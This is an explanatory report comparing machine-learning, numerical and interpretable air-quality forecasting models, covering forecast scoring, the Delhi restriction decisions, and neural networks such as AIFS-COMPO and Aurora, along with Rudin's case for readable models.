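# Accuracy and interpretability in machine-learning air-quality forecasts used by environmental agencies

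## How agencies forecast air quality and why some models are hard to read

An air-quality forecast estimates how much pollution the air over a city or region will contain in the coming hours or days. Environmental agencies publish these forecasts so that people can protect themselves and, in some places, so that governments can cut traffic, building work or industrial activity before pollution gets worse. Agencies are most concerned with ozone, nitrogen dioxide and airborne particles. PM10 refers to particles up to 10 micrometres across, and PM2.5 to those up to 2.5 micrometres. Forecasters report both in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

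For decades agencies relied on simple statistical equations, numerical models of the atmosphere and the judgement of experienced staff. Researchers have since added machine-learning models, which learn from historical records how weather and past pollution relate to future pollution. These models often match or beat the older methods on average error, but the staff who issue forecasts frequently cannot explain why a model predicted a particular value. Specialists disagree about whether agencies should choose the model that forecasts best in tests, keep to models that a person can interpret, accept a complex model with an explanation computed afterwards, or build known physics and chemistry into the model.

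### From monitors to a public alert

In the United States, the National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), has run a national air quality forecasting system since 2004. According to NOAA's *Air Quality Forecasters Workshop*, the system is meant to give numerical guidance to state and local forecasters. State and city agencies then decide what to tell the public. *NOAA Air Quality Program* (Jung, Kain and Garrett, 2024) describes close work with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and with these local agencies, whose needs NOAA collects at a yearly workshop.

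Forecasts start with readings from monitoring stations, which AirNow, the EPA's public reporting service, gathers. The stations are accurate but far apart, and each reading describes only the current air at one spot. To forecast tomorrow's air across a continent, NOAA uses a chemical transport model, a numerical model that computes pollution from emissions, weather and chemical equations.

*Updates and evaluation of NOAA's online-coupled air quality model version 7 (AQMv7)* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how NOAA's current model works. The model divides the air over North America into cells 13 kilometres wide, stacked in 64 layers from the ground to the top of the stratosphere. A weather model supplies wind, temperature and rain for each cell. Emissions from vehicles and factories come from a 2016 national inventory, and smoke emissions come from satellite detections of fires.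 The model also includes gases from vegetation and dust from dry soil. At each time step, the weather model moves pollutants between cells while the EPA's CMAQ model calculates how they react and how much settles on the ground.

Ozone illustrates why forecasters need a separate model for the chemistry. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a free oxygen atom, which combines with ordinary oxygen to form ozone. The nitric oxide then destroys ozone, unless organic vapours from fuel, solvents and trees use up the nitric oxide first. Extra exhaust can therefore raise ozone in one place and lower it in another. This account comes from the EPA's 2003 forecasting guidelines, which are still available on AirNow (2020).

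The model's forecasts can be wrong in a consistent direction. Li and colleagues ran the model for June to August 2023, a summer of heavy wildfires in Canada and the north-western United States. It underestimated PM2.5 most severely near the fires and downwind of them. Newer chemistry cut the average error in daily peak ozone by 8 to 12 per cent but did not improve the smoke forecasts. Because statistical methods can partly remove repeated errors, NOAA applies a bias correction, which adjusts the model's output towards observations.

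A forecaster then takes over, and the EPA's 2003 guidelines give a sample morning. From 9:00 the forecaster downloads and checks monitor data, then spends half an hour on weather maps. At 10:15 the forecaster runs a statistical equation for ozone, then spends the next half hour weighing all of this against experience. The EPA rated this last method the most accurate of the eight it compared, though the rating predates modern machine learning. The forecast and a written discussion are out by 11:30. Agencies still divide the work between models and forecasters. At NOAA's workshop in January 2026, agencies from Maryland to Montana reported on how the national model had performed for them, and Minnesota's agency reported on its smoke forecasts for the 2025 fire season. The workshop also included a NOAA talk on forecasting with machine learning, which can correct the numerical model's bias, serve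 as the forecaster's statistical equation, or replace the numerical model.

The public sees only the alerts at the end of the forecasting process. Defra's *New air quality alerts service launched* (2026) announced on 27 August that anyone in the UK could choose an area, such as a home or workplace, and receive a text message or email when forecasters expect high pollution there. The service covers PM2.5, PM10, nitrogen dioxide, ozone and sulphur dioxide. The announcement does not name the model behind the forecasts. That information is of little use to someone deciding whether to go for a run, but the officials responsible for the warnings need it.

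### When a forecast triggers restrictions: Delhi

Officials in Delhi can close a building site because of a forecast, whereas a British alert leaves the decision to the person who receives it. Delhi's Graded Response Action Plan ties restrictions to the Air Quality Index (AQI), which combines the concentrations of several pollutants into one number. Stage I covers an index of 201 to 300, Stage II 301 to 400, Stage III 401 to 450, and Stage IV anything higher. The Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM) runs the plan across the capital and the surrounding districts. Under the rule in CAQM (2023), Stage III applies when Delhi's daily average AQI reaches 401, or when India's two government forecasting institutes expect it to.

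The Commission acted on a forecast on 6 November 2026, two days before Diwali. The index that day was 382, still in the Stage II range, but the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology forecast "severe" air from 7 to 9 November, according to Mufti's *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR* (2026). The Commission banned non-essential construction and demolition across the region and restricted diesel generators and older petrol and diesel cars. Stone crushers had to close unless they ran on clean fuel, and the youngest schoolchildren moved to online lessons, according to Prokerala's *GRAP III imposed in Delhi-NCR amid rising pollution levels* (2026).

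Delhi's average did not reach the severe range on the first two days. Sakshi Post's *Delhi Air Pollution* (2026) gave city averages of 369 for 7 November and 376 for 8 November, and an early-morning reading of 366 on 9 November, when 12 of 59 stations were in the severe range. The two averages were about 25 to 30 points below severe, so the forecast was a false alarm by these figures. But the restrictions may have lowered the index, and nobody can observe what it would have been without them. The measurements are also doubtful. The New Indian Express' *Delhi AQI data under scrutiny as monitoring stations go offline* (2026) reported that several stations went offline as pollution peaked on Diwali night, and that official figures probably understated it. Most of the missing readings appeared later, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi's updated Diwali air quality data reveals sharp pollution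 spikes* (2026), though gaps remained.

A year earlier the Commission had made the opposite mistake. One weekend in November 2025 the index fell from 391 in the morning to 365 by 5 pm, and the Commission held back Stage III after reviewing the readings and the institutes' forecasts, as The Pioneer's *CAQM holds back GRAP Stage III amidst better air readings* (2025) reported. The following Tuesday the index jumped from 362 to 425, and the Commission imposed the curbs only after the air had become severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi Air Quality Turns 'Severe'; Centre Invokes GRAP Stage 3 Curbs* (2025). Imposing curbs too early costs builders and drivers money, while imposing them too late harms residents' health. To learn whether its forecasts tend to be too high or too low, an agency has to compare them with the readings that follow.

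### Keeping score

Forecast scores either measure how far the forecast number is from the observed number or count how often a forecaster correctly predicts an exceedance, a period when a pollutant is above a set threshold.

Write f for a forecast, o for the matching observation, ō for the average of the observations and N for the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss:

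MAE = (1/N) × Σ |f − o|

The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging, so a few large misses count for more than many small ones:

RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σ (f − o)²]

R² compares the squared misses with the natural variation in the observations. A perfect forecast scores 1, always forecasting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative:

R² = 1 − Σ (f − o)² / Σ (o − ō)²

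None of these means much without a baseline for comparison. The usual minimum standard is the persistence forecast, which assumes that conditions will stay as last observed. It does surprisingly well because the same weather system often sits over a region for days, but it fails when pollution rises suddenly, which is when a forecast is most needed. By Mufti's figures, Delhi's index was 117 on 31 October 2026 and 261 the next day, when persistence would have forecast 117.

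For exceedances the two basic measures are the hit rate, which is the share of actual exceedances that the forecaster predicted, and the false alarm ratio, which is the share of predicted exceedances that never happened:

Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

AirNow's guidelines include eleven invented days of peak ozone, in parts per billion (ppb), which are enough to work through all five measures.

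| July | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 80 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Forecaster | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 60 |
| Persistence | 70 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 |

The forecaster was right on six days, 10 ppb too low on three, and 30 ppb too high on two. The absolute errors add up to 90 ppb, which gives an MAE of 8.2 ppb over the 11 days. The squared errors add up to 2,100, which gives an RMSE of 13.8 ppb. The MAE and RMSE for persistence, and the exceedance counts at two thresholds, are as follows.

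| Measure | Forecaster | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 8.2 ppb | 13.6 ppb |
| RMSE | 13.8 ppb | 18.3 ppb |
| R² | 0.24 | −0.34 |
| Hit rate, 85 ppb or more | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| False alarm ratio, 85 ppb or more | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Hit rate, 105 ppb or more | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| False alarm ratio, 105 ppb or more | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

At a threshold of 85 ppb, the US standard when the EPA wrote the guidelines, the forecaster is perfect. At 105 ppb, it catches no more of the days above that level than persistence does and raises more false alarms, although its mean absolute error (MAE) is far lower. A model with a lower MAE can therefore be worse at predicting the days on which an agency has to act.

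Researchers use the name R² for two different quantities. Some report the result of the formula above, and others report the square of the correlation between forecasts and observations. For the forecaster above, the correlation is 0.77 and its square is 0.59, more than twice the 0.24 that the formula gives. Correlation can be high even when forecasts that rise and fall with the observations swing too widely, as this forecaster's did.

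The percentage of days forecast correctly is equally misleading where bad days are rare. AirNow's guidelines describe two imaginary forecasting programmes over 180 days. The one in a large, polluted city predicts 30 exceedances and gets 22 right, out of 42 that occur. The one in a small city predicts 14 and gets 3 right, out of 9. The small city's forecasts are correct on 91 per cent of days and the large city's on 84 per cent, but the small city's false alarm ratio, the share of its predicted exceedances that don't occur, is 79 per cent against 27. If the small city's staff had forecast clean air every day, they would have been right 95 per cent of the time without warning of any exceedance. The EPA called the false alarm ratio the false alarm "rate", but many forecasters use that name for false alarms as a share of all clean days. That share is 6 per cent for the small city, so a reader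 has to check which of the two a study reports.

Which type of forecast error is more acceptable depends on how the forecast is used. The EPA advised agencies to lean towards overprediction for public health warnings. For programmes that ask people to leave the car at home, it advised keeping false alarms few, since people stop listening after too many.

### Where opacity comes from

Every model on the scoreboard produces a number, but the models vary widely in how far a person can trace that number back to its causes. Three sizes of model show the range.

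The smallest is a regression, an equation that multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. AirNow's guidelines reproduce one for average winter PM2.5 in Salt Lake City:

PM2.5 = 53.429 + 3.382 × holiday − 0.189 × precipitation − 0.31 × maximum temperature − 0.541 × surface wind + 1.008 × (upper-air temperature − minimum temperature) + 0.838 × stability + 0.183 × dew point − 0.292 × upper wind

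"Stability" is the air temperature about three kilometres up minus the day's maximum at the surface. When the upper air is warm relative to the ground, it acts as a lid that traps smoke in the valley. If the upper air is 5 °C warmer all day and nothing else changes, the forecast rises by 5 × (1.008 + 0.838), or 9.2 µg/m³. The holiday term is 2 between Christmas Eve and New Year's Day, which adds 6.8 µg/m³. Readers can check this arithmetic by hand and also question the equation. For example, an inch of rain lowers the forecast by less than 0.2 µg/m³, which looks odd because rain washes particles out of the air. The wind and stability terms probably already account for most of a storm's effect. A coefficient shows exactly how an input changes the forecast, which can differ from the input's physical effect on the air.

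A decision tree produces a forecast through a series of yes-or-no questions. The guidelines show one from 1988 for ozone in the Los Angeles basin, for which software chose the questions from 73 candidate variables and sorted 1,096 days into ten groups. If the upper-air temperature is 20 °C, the temperature at a somewhat lower altitude is 23 °C and the morning wind at the airport is south-easterly, the forecast is 182 ppb. A reader can trace the path to that forecast, but small changes in the inputs can have large effects. Raising the second temperature from 23 to 25 °C increases the forecast to 230 ppb.

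Modellers smooth out such leaps, and usually gain accuracy, by combining hundreds of trees into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different sample of the data, and the forecast is the average of the trees' predictions. In boosted ensembles, such as those built with the LightGBM software, each new tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. An ensemble of 500 trees, each as small as the Los Angeles one, has 5,000 end groups, and every forecast combines 500 of them. Each rule is still a simple question about temperature or wind, but nobody can hold all 500 answers in mind. Nor can anyone tell from one rule which way the total will move, because a later tree may cancel what an earlier one added.

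"Ensemble" can also mean a set of chemical transport models that forecasting centres run side by side, publishing the average or median. An agency could issue any one member's forecast alone, and wide disagreement among the members is a sign that the forecast for tomorrow is uncertain. In a machine-learning ensemble of 500 trees, a single tree usually forecasts poorly, and if the ensemble is boosted, each tree is only a small correction.

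The individual weights in a neural network cannot be interpreted on their own. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up at a set of intermediate points called nodes, passes each sum through a curved function, then weights and adds the results again. With the eight predictors of the Salt Lake City equation and one intermediate layer of ten nodes, a network has 101 adjustable numbers, compared with nine in the equation. No single weight shows that warm upper air raises PM2.5, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others. Deep learning models stack many such layers. Aurora, a Microsoft network that forecasts weather and air pollution, has more than a billion parameters, and reading them would not explain its forecast for any city.

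A model can be very large without being opaque in this way. NOAA's chemical transport model is too large for anyone to read through, but its parts have names such as deposition, sunlight-driven reactions and fire smoke. Li and colleagues describe a module that lets users scale the emissions of a chosen source, pollutant or region. A modeller who wonders whether wildfires explain a high forecast can cut the fire emissions and run the model again. The result shows how much the forecast depends on fire emissions, but it applies to the real air only as far as the model is right about smoke.

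### Readable, explained, disclosed, checkable

*Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches for Forecasting and Predicting Air Pollution* (Houdou, El Badisy and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the reason behind a decision. An interpretable model's own structure shows how each input changes the forecast, as in the Salt Lake City equation and the Los Angeles tree.

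A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a trained model's forecasts. It may be local, covering a single forecast, or global, covering the model's average behaviour. Many such methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. They vary the inputs and infer which ones mattered from how the forecast changes. Houdou and colleagues found SHAP in 46 per cent of the studies they reviewed, more often than any other method. SHAP divides a forecast among the inputs according to a rule from game theory. A reader can inspect the calculation that produced a regression's forecast, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a second calculation that may disagree with the model's own.

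Houdou and colleagues found that only 56 of 480 studies that predicted air pollution with machine learning interpreted their models. That count is a little low because they also excluded 34 papers whose interpretable models had low accuracy. This exclusion also means that their sample can't be used to compare the accuracy of interpretable models with that of other models.

Transparency means that a model's owners let others see its code, parameters, training data and test results. Researchers often use the word for readability as well, as Houdou and colleagues do when they describe readable models as transparent. A consultancy could sell an agency the Salt Lake City equation but keep the coefficients secret, which a contract clause would fix. If a company published every weight of a billion-parameter network, outsiders could rerun it and look for failures, but an agency's staff would still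 be unable to say why it forecast high pollution on a particular day. An agency spends money on the wrong problem if it demands openness when the model is too complex to read, or buys an explanation tool when the supplier is withholding information about the model.

A forecast is auditable if someone outside the forecasting team can later reconstruct and check it. This requires records of the inputs as they stood on the morning of the forecast, the model version, the raw and corrected output, any change the forecaster made, and the observations that followed. The EPA's guidelines already recommended much of this, including forms on which staff note their data and reasoning. If a forecast missed by more than 30 ppb or two index categories, the forecaster was to write several pages on what happened, why the forecast had seemed right and what to change.

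An agency can meet that standard even with a model nobody can interpret, as long as it saves everything. If it overwrites the previous day's inputs, it can fail even with a one-line equation. The observations matter as much as the model. To check the Delhi forecast of 6 November 2026, for example, an auditor would need the Diwali-night readings from the stations that went offline. Some of those readings were still missing when The New Indian Express reported on the updated data.

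## The case for choosing the model with the best tested forecasts

An agency that saves its forecasts and the readings that follow can measure how accurate a model is without understanding how it works. On one view, the agency should choose a model on that measure alone. It would run the candidates over the same period, check their forecasts against readings from the same monitors and adopt the most accurate one, even if nobody can interpret it.

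### Checking the forecast instead of the model

Air pollution suits this approach because forecasts can be checked quickly. Monitors will show by tomorrow night whether a forecast for tomorrow was right. A city that issues daily forecasts for 30 stations, one, two and three days ahead, can compare almost 33,000 forecasts with measurements each year. Climate modellers cannot check a projection for 2080 this way, so they need other reasons to trust it, such as how the model works.

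*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on climate models, uses the term "instrumental understanding" for knowing that a model has passed a functional test, and treats this as a first step towards explaining the model. A supporter of choosing models by forecast skill could reply that the first step is enough for air-quality forecasts, which are tested every day. If an interpretable model misses more exceedances than an uninterpretable one, choosing it leaves people with asthma unwarned on more polluted days. Agencies have also relied for decades on the judgement of experienced forecasters, which is not interpretable either, since the reasons they write down later are also post-hoc explanations.

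The argument is weaker for exceedance days, which matter most, because there are few of them. The small city in AirNow's example had nine in 180 days. If a model has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each exceedance, the probability that it catches exactly k of the nine is the number of ways to choose k from nine, divided by 512. Adding the probabilities for three, four, five and six gives a 420/512, or 82 per cent, chance that it catches between three and six. The same model could easily catch 33 per cent one season and 67 per cent the next, and the agency would need many seasons to tell it apart from a rival that catches 60 per cent in the long run.

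Agencies can estimate a model's hit rate more reliably by running it over past years that its developers kept out of training and by pooling exceedances from many cities. This is better than choosing by average error, which is tempting because it stabilizes much faster than the hit rate. These two steps help little where a forecast triggers restrictions, as in Delhi, because the restrictions may change the reading used to check the forecast.

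### Whether numerical models are easier to follow

Supporters of choosing by forecast skill also argue that agencies already depend on models whose workings they can't follow. A state forecaster who downloads NOAA's guidance cannot retrace the calculations for 64 layers of air over a continent. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that large climate models can be too complex for anyone to track, that their parts interact, so the combined effect isn't simply the sum of the separate effects, and that a model can get the right answer for the wrong reasons.

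They reply that the people who build numerical models can often trace an error to a specific part of the model, which they call component-level understanding. In 1995, for example, Gleckler and colleagues studied climate models that implied ocean heat was flowing the wrong way in part of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, because the models differed widely in how clouds affected the Earth's energy budget. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones, the implied flow turned towards the pole. In a more recent climate model, researchers traced an unstable simulation of the last ice age to wrong values for cloud particles, which they then corrected. Methods such as SHAP don't provide this understanding, because they don't show which part of the model produced a result.

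Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing physics and AI enhances accuracy and diagnostic capabilities*, examined a January 2023 pollution episode in Beijing for which a chemical transport model had forecast too much PM2.5. They added a calculation that tracks errors as the wind carries them, and traced the excess on 15 January to the upwind provinces of Shanxi and Shandong. This located the error in space and time, but could not separate errors in emissions from errors in the winds or in the estimated height to which the pollution mixed.

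The ability to trace an error to its cause is more useful to a model's developers than to the agencies that use it. Tracing an error takes specialists and time, and the morning forecaster has neither. The forecaster needs a warning that the model tends to go wrong in certain conditions, which ordinary testing can supply. NOAA's developers learned of their model's smoke errors by comparing its forecasts with measurements. Knowing the cause of an error helps developers repair the model, and it gives officials a credible expert to turn to when a forecast fails. O'Loughlin and colleagues themselves say that decision-makers needn't understand a model in detail but may want an explanation from an expert who does.

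Developers can sometimes trace errors in neural networks too. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a weather network that became unstable in forecasts of ten days or more. Its developers suspected a mathematical step that treated the globe as a flat map with joined edges, which fails at the poles. After they replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, the network ran stably for up to a year. That repair concerned the network's geometry, but it is much harder to find the part of a network that handles, for example, rain washing out particles, because nobody designed a part for that purpose.

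### How AIFS-COMPO makes a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is well placed to compare numerical and neural-network models because it has built both. It runs the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS) for the European Commission. The service's numerical model, IFS-COMPO, forecasts pollution worldwide five days ahead, twice a day. *AIFS-COMPO* (Harder, Flemming and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that does the same job.

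The network starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one for the present and one for three hours earlier. Each contains 187 variables on a grid of points about 80 kilometres apart. The variables include wind, temperature and humidity at 13 pressure levels, five gases at the same levels and near the ground, and three sizes of particle at the surface. Another is aerosol optical depth, which measures how much sunlight particles block in a column of air. The network also receives fixed or predictable inputs such as terrain, the time of day and the angle of the sun. It doesn't receive emissions data, so an agency can't use it to estimate what would happen if traffic fell by half.

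The calculation has three parts. The encoder gathers the values at neighbouring points and condenses them onto a coarser grid with points about 210 kilometres apart. The processor, a transformer with 16 layers, updates each coarse point using information from others around it, calculating in each layer how much weight to give each of them. The decoder spreads the result back over the original grid to forecast the state of the atmosphere three hours from now. The network then uses this forecast and the present snapshot to predict the next three hours. Forty of these three-hour steps make a five-day forecast.

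Nothing in an ordinary neural network prevents it from forecasting less than no ozone. AIFS-COMPO therefore passes each pollutant x through a simple function:

output = max(0, x)

The developers had to adjust the data to make this work. They subtract the average from each weather variable and divide by the standard deviation, so zero means "average". They only divide the pollutants under this constraint, so zero still means that none is present. The rule excludes one kind of impossible forecast, but it doesn't ensure that pollutants react with each other in the right proportions.

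Harder and colleagues trained the network in three stages:

1. It learned to predict one three-hour step from the CAMS reanalysis for 2003 to 2023, a reconstruction made with a single version of the numerical model. This stage took 250,000 training iterations.
2. It continued for 60,000 iterations on data from the operational system for 2019 to 2023, because that system had changed a good deal since the version behind the reanalysis.
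3. It practised on chains of steps, which the developers lengthened gradually from one to 24, or three days, so that it learned to limit errors that build up when it uses its own forecasts as inputs.

The process took about five days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). The developers tested the network after each stage. After the first, the correlation between its PM10 forecasts and the observations fell almost to zero by the second day of the forecast. After the second, the errors grew far more slowly, but the network was still less accurate than the numerical model, and it became competitive only after the third.

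### Its scores, and why ECMWF has kept the numerical model

For the main test, Harder and colleagues compared the network and the numerical model with 2024 readings from monitors in North America, Europe and China. The training data did not include 2024 or any readings from these monitors. The network had a lower RMSE for PM2.5 in North America and China and for PM10 in Europe and China. The two systems were about equal for PM2.5 in Europe and PM10 in North America. The network's advantage was largest in China.

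The network generally forecast surface gases as well as the numerical model or better, again with the largest gains in China. Results for sulphur dioxide in Europe were mixed and depended on the time of day.

These results are good, but they don't transfer directly to a city. The European monitors were rural background stations, chosen for their distance from traffic. A grid cell 80 kilometres wide covers about 6,400 square kilometres, several times the area of Delhi, so the network can't distinguish a main road from a park.

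The network produces a five-day forecast in 50 seconds on one GPU. The numerical model needs about 1,000 seconds on 8,000 ordinary processors, or roughly 2,200 processor-hours. Part of the difference comes from the numerical model's finer grid, which has points about 40 kilometres apart and around four times as many of them. Even so, the network uses little enough computing to allow forecasts beyond five days.

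The network did less well when Harder and colleagues used the CAMS analysis as the reference. The analysis estimates current conditions by combining observations with a short forecast from the numerical model. At short lead times the network had larger errors than the numerical model for all three particle sizes. It became more accurate on PM2.5 after one to three days, but never on PM10. It was also worse throughout on total nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide in the air column, and much worse on total ozone.

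Testing forecasts against the analysis favors the numerical model, because its own short forecasts go into the analysis. For nitrogen dioxide near the ground, the network had a much larger error than the numerical model against the analysis, but matched or beat it against monitors. A health agency should give more weight to the monitors, since they measure the air that people breathe. But most public alerts concern today or tomorrow, the lead times at which the network was weakest against the analysis.

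ECMWF (2026) released the network's forecasts on 16 October as experimental charts extending to ten days. Laurence Rouil, the director of CAMS, said that the numerical system "remains the benchmark for accuracy and reliability". ECMWF could not simply switch to the network in any case. The network doesn't combine observations into a starting state, so each of its runs begins from an analysis that the numerical system produces.

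### Aurora and AI-GAMFS

Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapted it to air pollution with CAMS data. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) describes the pollution version, which covers the globe in cells 0.4 degrees wide, about 44 kilometres at the equator, and groups them three by three into patches. An encoder turns each patch into lists of 512 numbers. A U-Net, a network that shrinks a map in stages and then enlarges it, combines local and continental patterns, and a decoder turns the result back into a map.

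Each step of Aurora's forecast covers 12 hours, so a city's rush-hour peaks can fall between two steps. Aurora receives typical monthly emissions of four pollutants, but they stay fixed during the forecast. Unlike AIFS-COMPO, it has no rule against negative concentrations.

The figure most often cited for Aurora's pollution forecasts is a share of "targets", each a combination of pollutant, altitude and lead time. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Breakthrough AI model could transform how we prepare for natural disasters* (2025), Aurora outperforms traditional models in 74 per cent of cases. Hu and colleagues report that Aurora matched or outperformed CAMS on 76 per cent of targets in a test from June to November 2022, and that its RMSE was within 20 per cent of the CAMS figure on 96 per cent of targets. Such a count gives carbon monoxide ten kilometres up the same weight as ozone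 at street level. Hu and colleagues also argue that high scores can't show whether Aurora has learned chemistry or only patterns in its training data.

In *Global and regional performance of the aurora foundation model*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to an agency's needs. They started a five-day forecast every five days throughout 2025 and compared the predicted PM2.5 with readings from 3,540 stations. For the average across Chinese stations, Aurora's RMSE was 25 per cent of the mean concentration, against 26 per cent for the CAMS forecast. That gap is too small to justify changing models, although Aurora's forecast costs far less to run.

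The regional results were worse. Aurora's forecasts for Europe were 30 per cent too low from January to March and 28 per cent too high from July to September. In East Asia they were 54 per cent too high in summer, when the air is relatively clean and a moderate error is a large percentage. The CAMS analysis has similar biases in East Asia in summer and Europe in winter. Li, Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in CAMS, the numerical model that produced Aurora's training data. They suggest that Aurora inherited some of the winter error from CAMS, whose estimates of smoke from wood-burning stoves are uncertain.

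AI-GAMFS, a Chinese neural network, forecasts airborne particles but not ozone or nitrogen dioxide. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences described it in *Advancing operational global aerosol forecasting with machine learning*, published in *Nature* in March 2026. It combines a transformer with a U-Net, and the team trained it on 42 years of reanalysis. According to the China Meteorological Administration's *World's First AI-driven Global Aerosol-Meteorology Forecasting System launched*, that amounts to 120,000 moments in time.

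In tests against ground-based observations, AI-GAMFS predicted aerosol optical depth and dust better than CAMS and several regional dust models. It also beat GEOS-FP, the American numerical system that supplies its starting data, on global optical depth and on the components of surface particles over the United States and China, and it predicted dust about as well. Optical depth covers the whole column of air, so smoke high up can raise it while street-level air stays clean. AI-GAMFS is already available on the early-warning platform of the World Meteorological Centre in Beijing, according to WMO's *AI-driven Global Aerosol-Meteorology Forecasting System*.

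| | AIFS-COMPO | Aurora (air pollution) | AI-GAMFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutants | Particles and five gases | Particles and five gases | Particles |
| Grid spacing | About 80 km | About 44 km at the equator | 50 km |
| Time between forecast steps | 3 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Range | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Starting data | CAMS analysis | CAMS analysis | GEOS-FP analysis |
| Time for a five-day forecast | 50 seconds | About 2 minutes in the 2025 test | Under 1 minute |

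### Which score should decide

An agency can't rank these three networks from their published results, because the tests used different years, stations and measures, and the 2025 test of Aurora did not include the other two. Ozone research has the same problem, and the European Geosciences Union's *Harnessing Machine Learning to Advance Tropospheric Ozone Science* lists the lack of shared benchmark datasets as a major hurdle. An agency that wants to choose by forecast skill therefore has to run the comparison itself, using data from its own stations.

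An agency also has to choose the measure with care, because RMSE can reward forecasts that are useless for warnings. Suppose a smoke plume will add 100 µg/m³ to one of two cities, with an even chance of either. A forecast of 50 for both cities is off by 50 in each, for a total squared error of 5,000. A forecast of 100 for one city and nothing for the other is exactly right half the time and off by 100 in both cities the other half, so its total squared error is either 0 or 20,000 and averages 10,000. The cautious forecast has the lower squared error, but if an alert requires an extra 75 µg/m³, it triggers no alert in either city.

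AIFS-COMPO was trained to minimise squared error, which Harder and colleagues give as one reason its maps look slightly smoother than the numerical model's. Li, Chen and colleagues found that Aurora's forecasts vary less from place to place than the CAMS analysis and tend to be too low when pollution is high. Aurora tracked a severe haze over northern and eastern China in December 2025 better than CAMS did, but it underestimated three high-pollution episodes there during the winter of 2023–24. In weather forecasting too, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that current AI models still did worse than ECMWF's numerical model on record heat, cold and wind, and recommended running both kinds of model in parallel.

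Harder and colleagues propose training future versions to forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single best guess. At the current network's speed, 50 alternative forecasts would take about 42 minutes on one GPU. In the smoke example, about half would put the plume over each city. The agency could then warn each city that it has an even chance of heavy smoke, and decide whether those odds justify closing schools.

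## The case for models whose workings can be read directly

When an agency closes schools because of a forecast, parents will want to know why. An agency that chose its model on forecast skill alone can answer only that the model has been right more often than the alternatives. Supporters of interpretable models think a public body should also be able to say which conditions produced that forecast and how much each one contributed, so they want agencies to use models simple enough for staff to read those amounts directly.

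### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The best-known case for this view is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She uses "black box" both for a model too complicated for anyone to follow and for one whose owner keeps it secret. She objects to explaining either kind with a second model built afterwards. If the second model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

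She also denies that black boxes are usually more accurate. She argues that simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well when the data consist of named, meaningful quantities. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but the team gained much more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and trying again. A forecaster could gain in the same way. If an equation implies that stronger wind raises pollution at one station, the wind may be bringing dust, or the wind sensor may be faulty.

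A readable model also makes it easier to add information the model lacks. The Salt Lake City equation has no term for wildfire smoke, so a forecaster who sees a plume approaching knows to raise the forecast. With a neural network, the forecaster may not know whether the forecast already accounts for the smoke, and could count it twice or not at all.

Rudin's remaining point is that a score with more inputs is more likely to contain an error. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a score contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 per cent. The Salt Lake City equation has eight inputs, so the chance is under 8 per cent, although an error in one of eight inputs will usually matter more than an error in one of 130.

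Rudin's claim about accuracy fits some air-quality forecasts better than others. A forecast for one station based on temperature, wind and yesterday's reading uses the kind of data she has in mind. AIFS-COMPO's world maps of 187 variables are closer to images, where she accepts that deep learning has large advantages. Houdou and colleagues disagree with her claim even for simpler data. They say researchers moved from linear regression and additive models to random forests and neural networks because the older models were readable but less accurate.

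### Applying the argument to air quality

Rudin herself uses an air-quality example. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from BreezoMeter, whose machine-learning model described the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities. Other models showed dangerous pollution, and people were finding ash on their cars. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) adds that Google was showing BreezoMeter's ratings in place of the EPA's index.

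This failure is better evidence against secret models than against complex ones. Rudin writes that the public will never learn why the model failed, because the company owned it. A readable model without smoke readings as inputs could have made the same mistake. But if its equation had been published, outsiders could have seen that smoke was not an input and warned people not to rely on the model during a fire.

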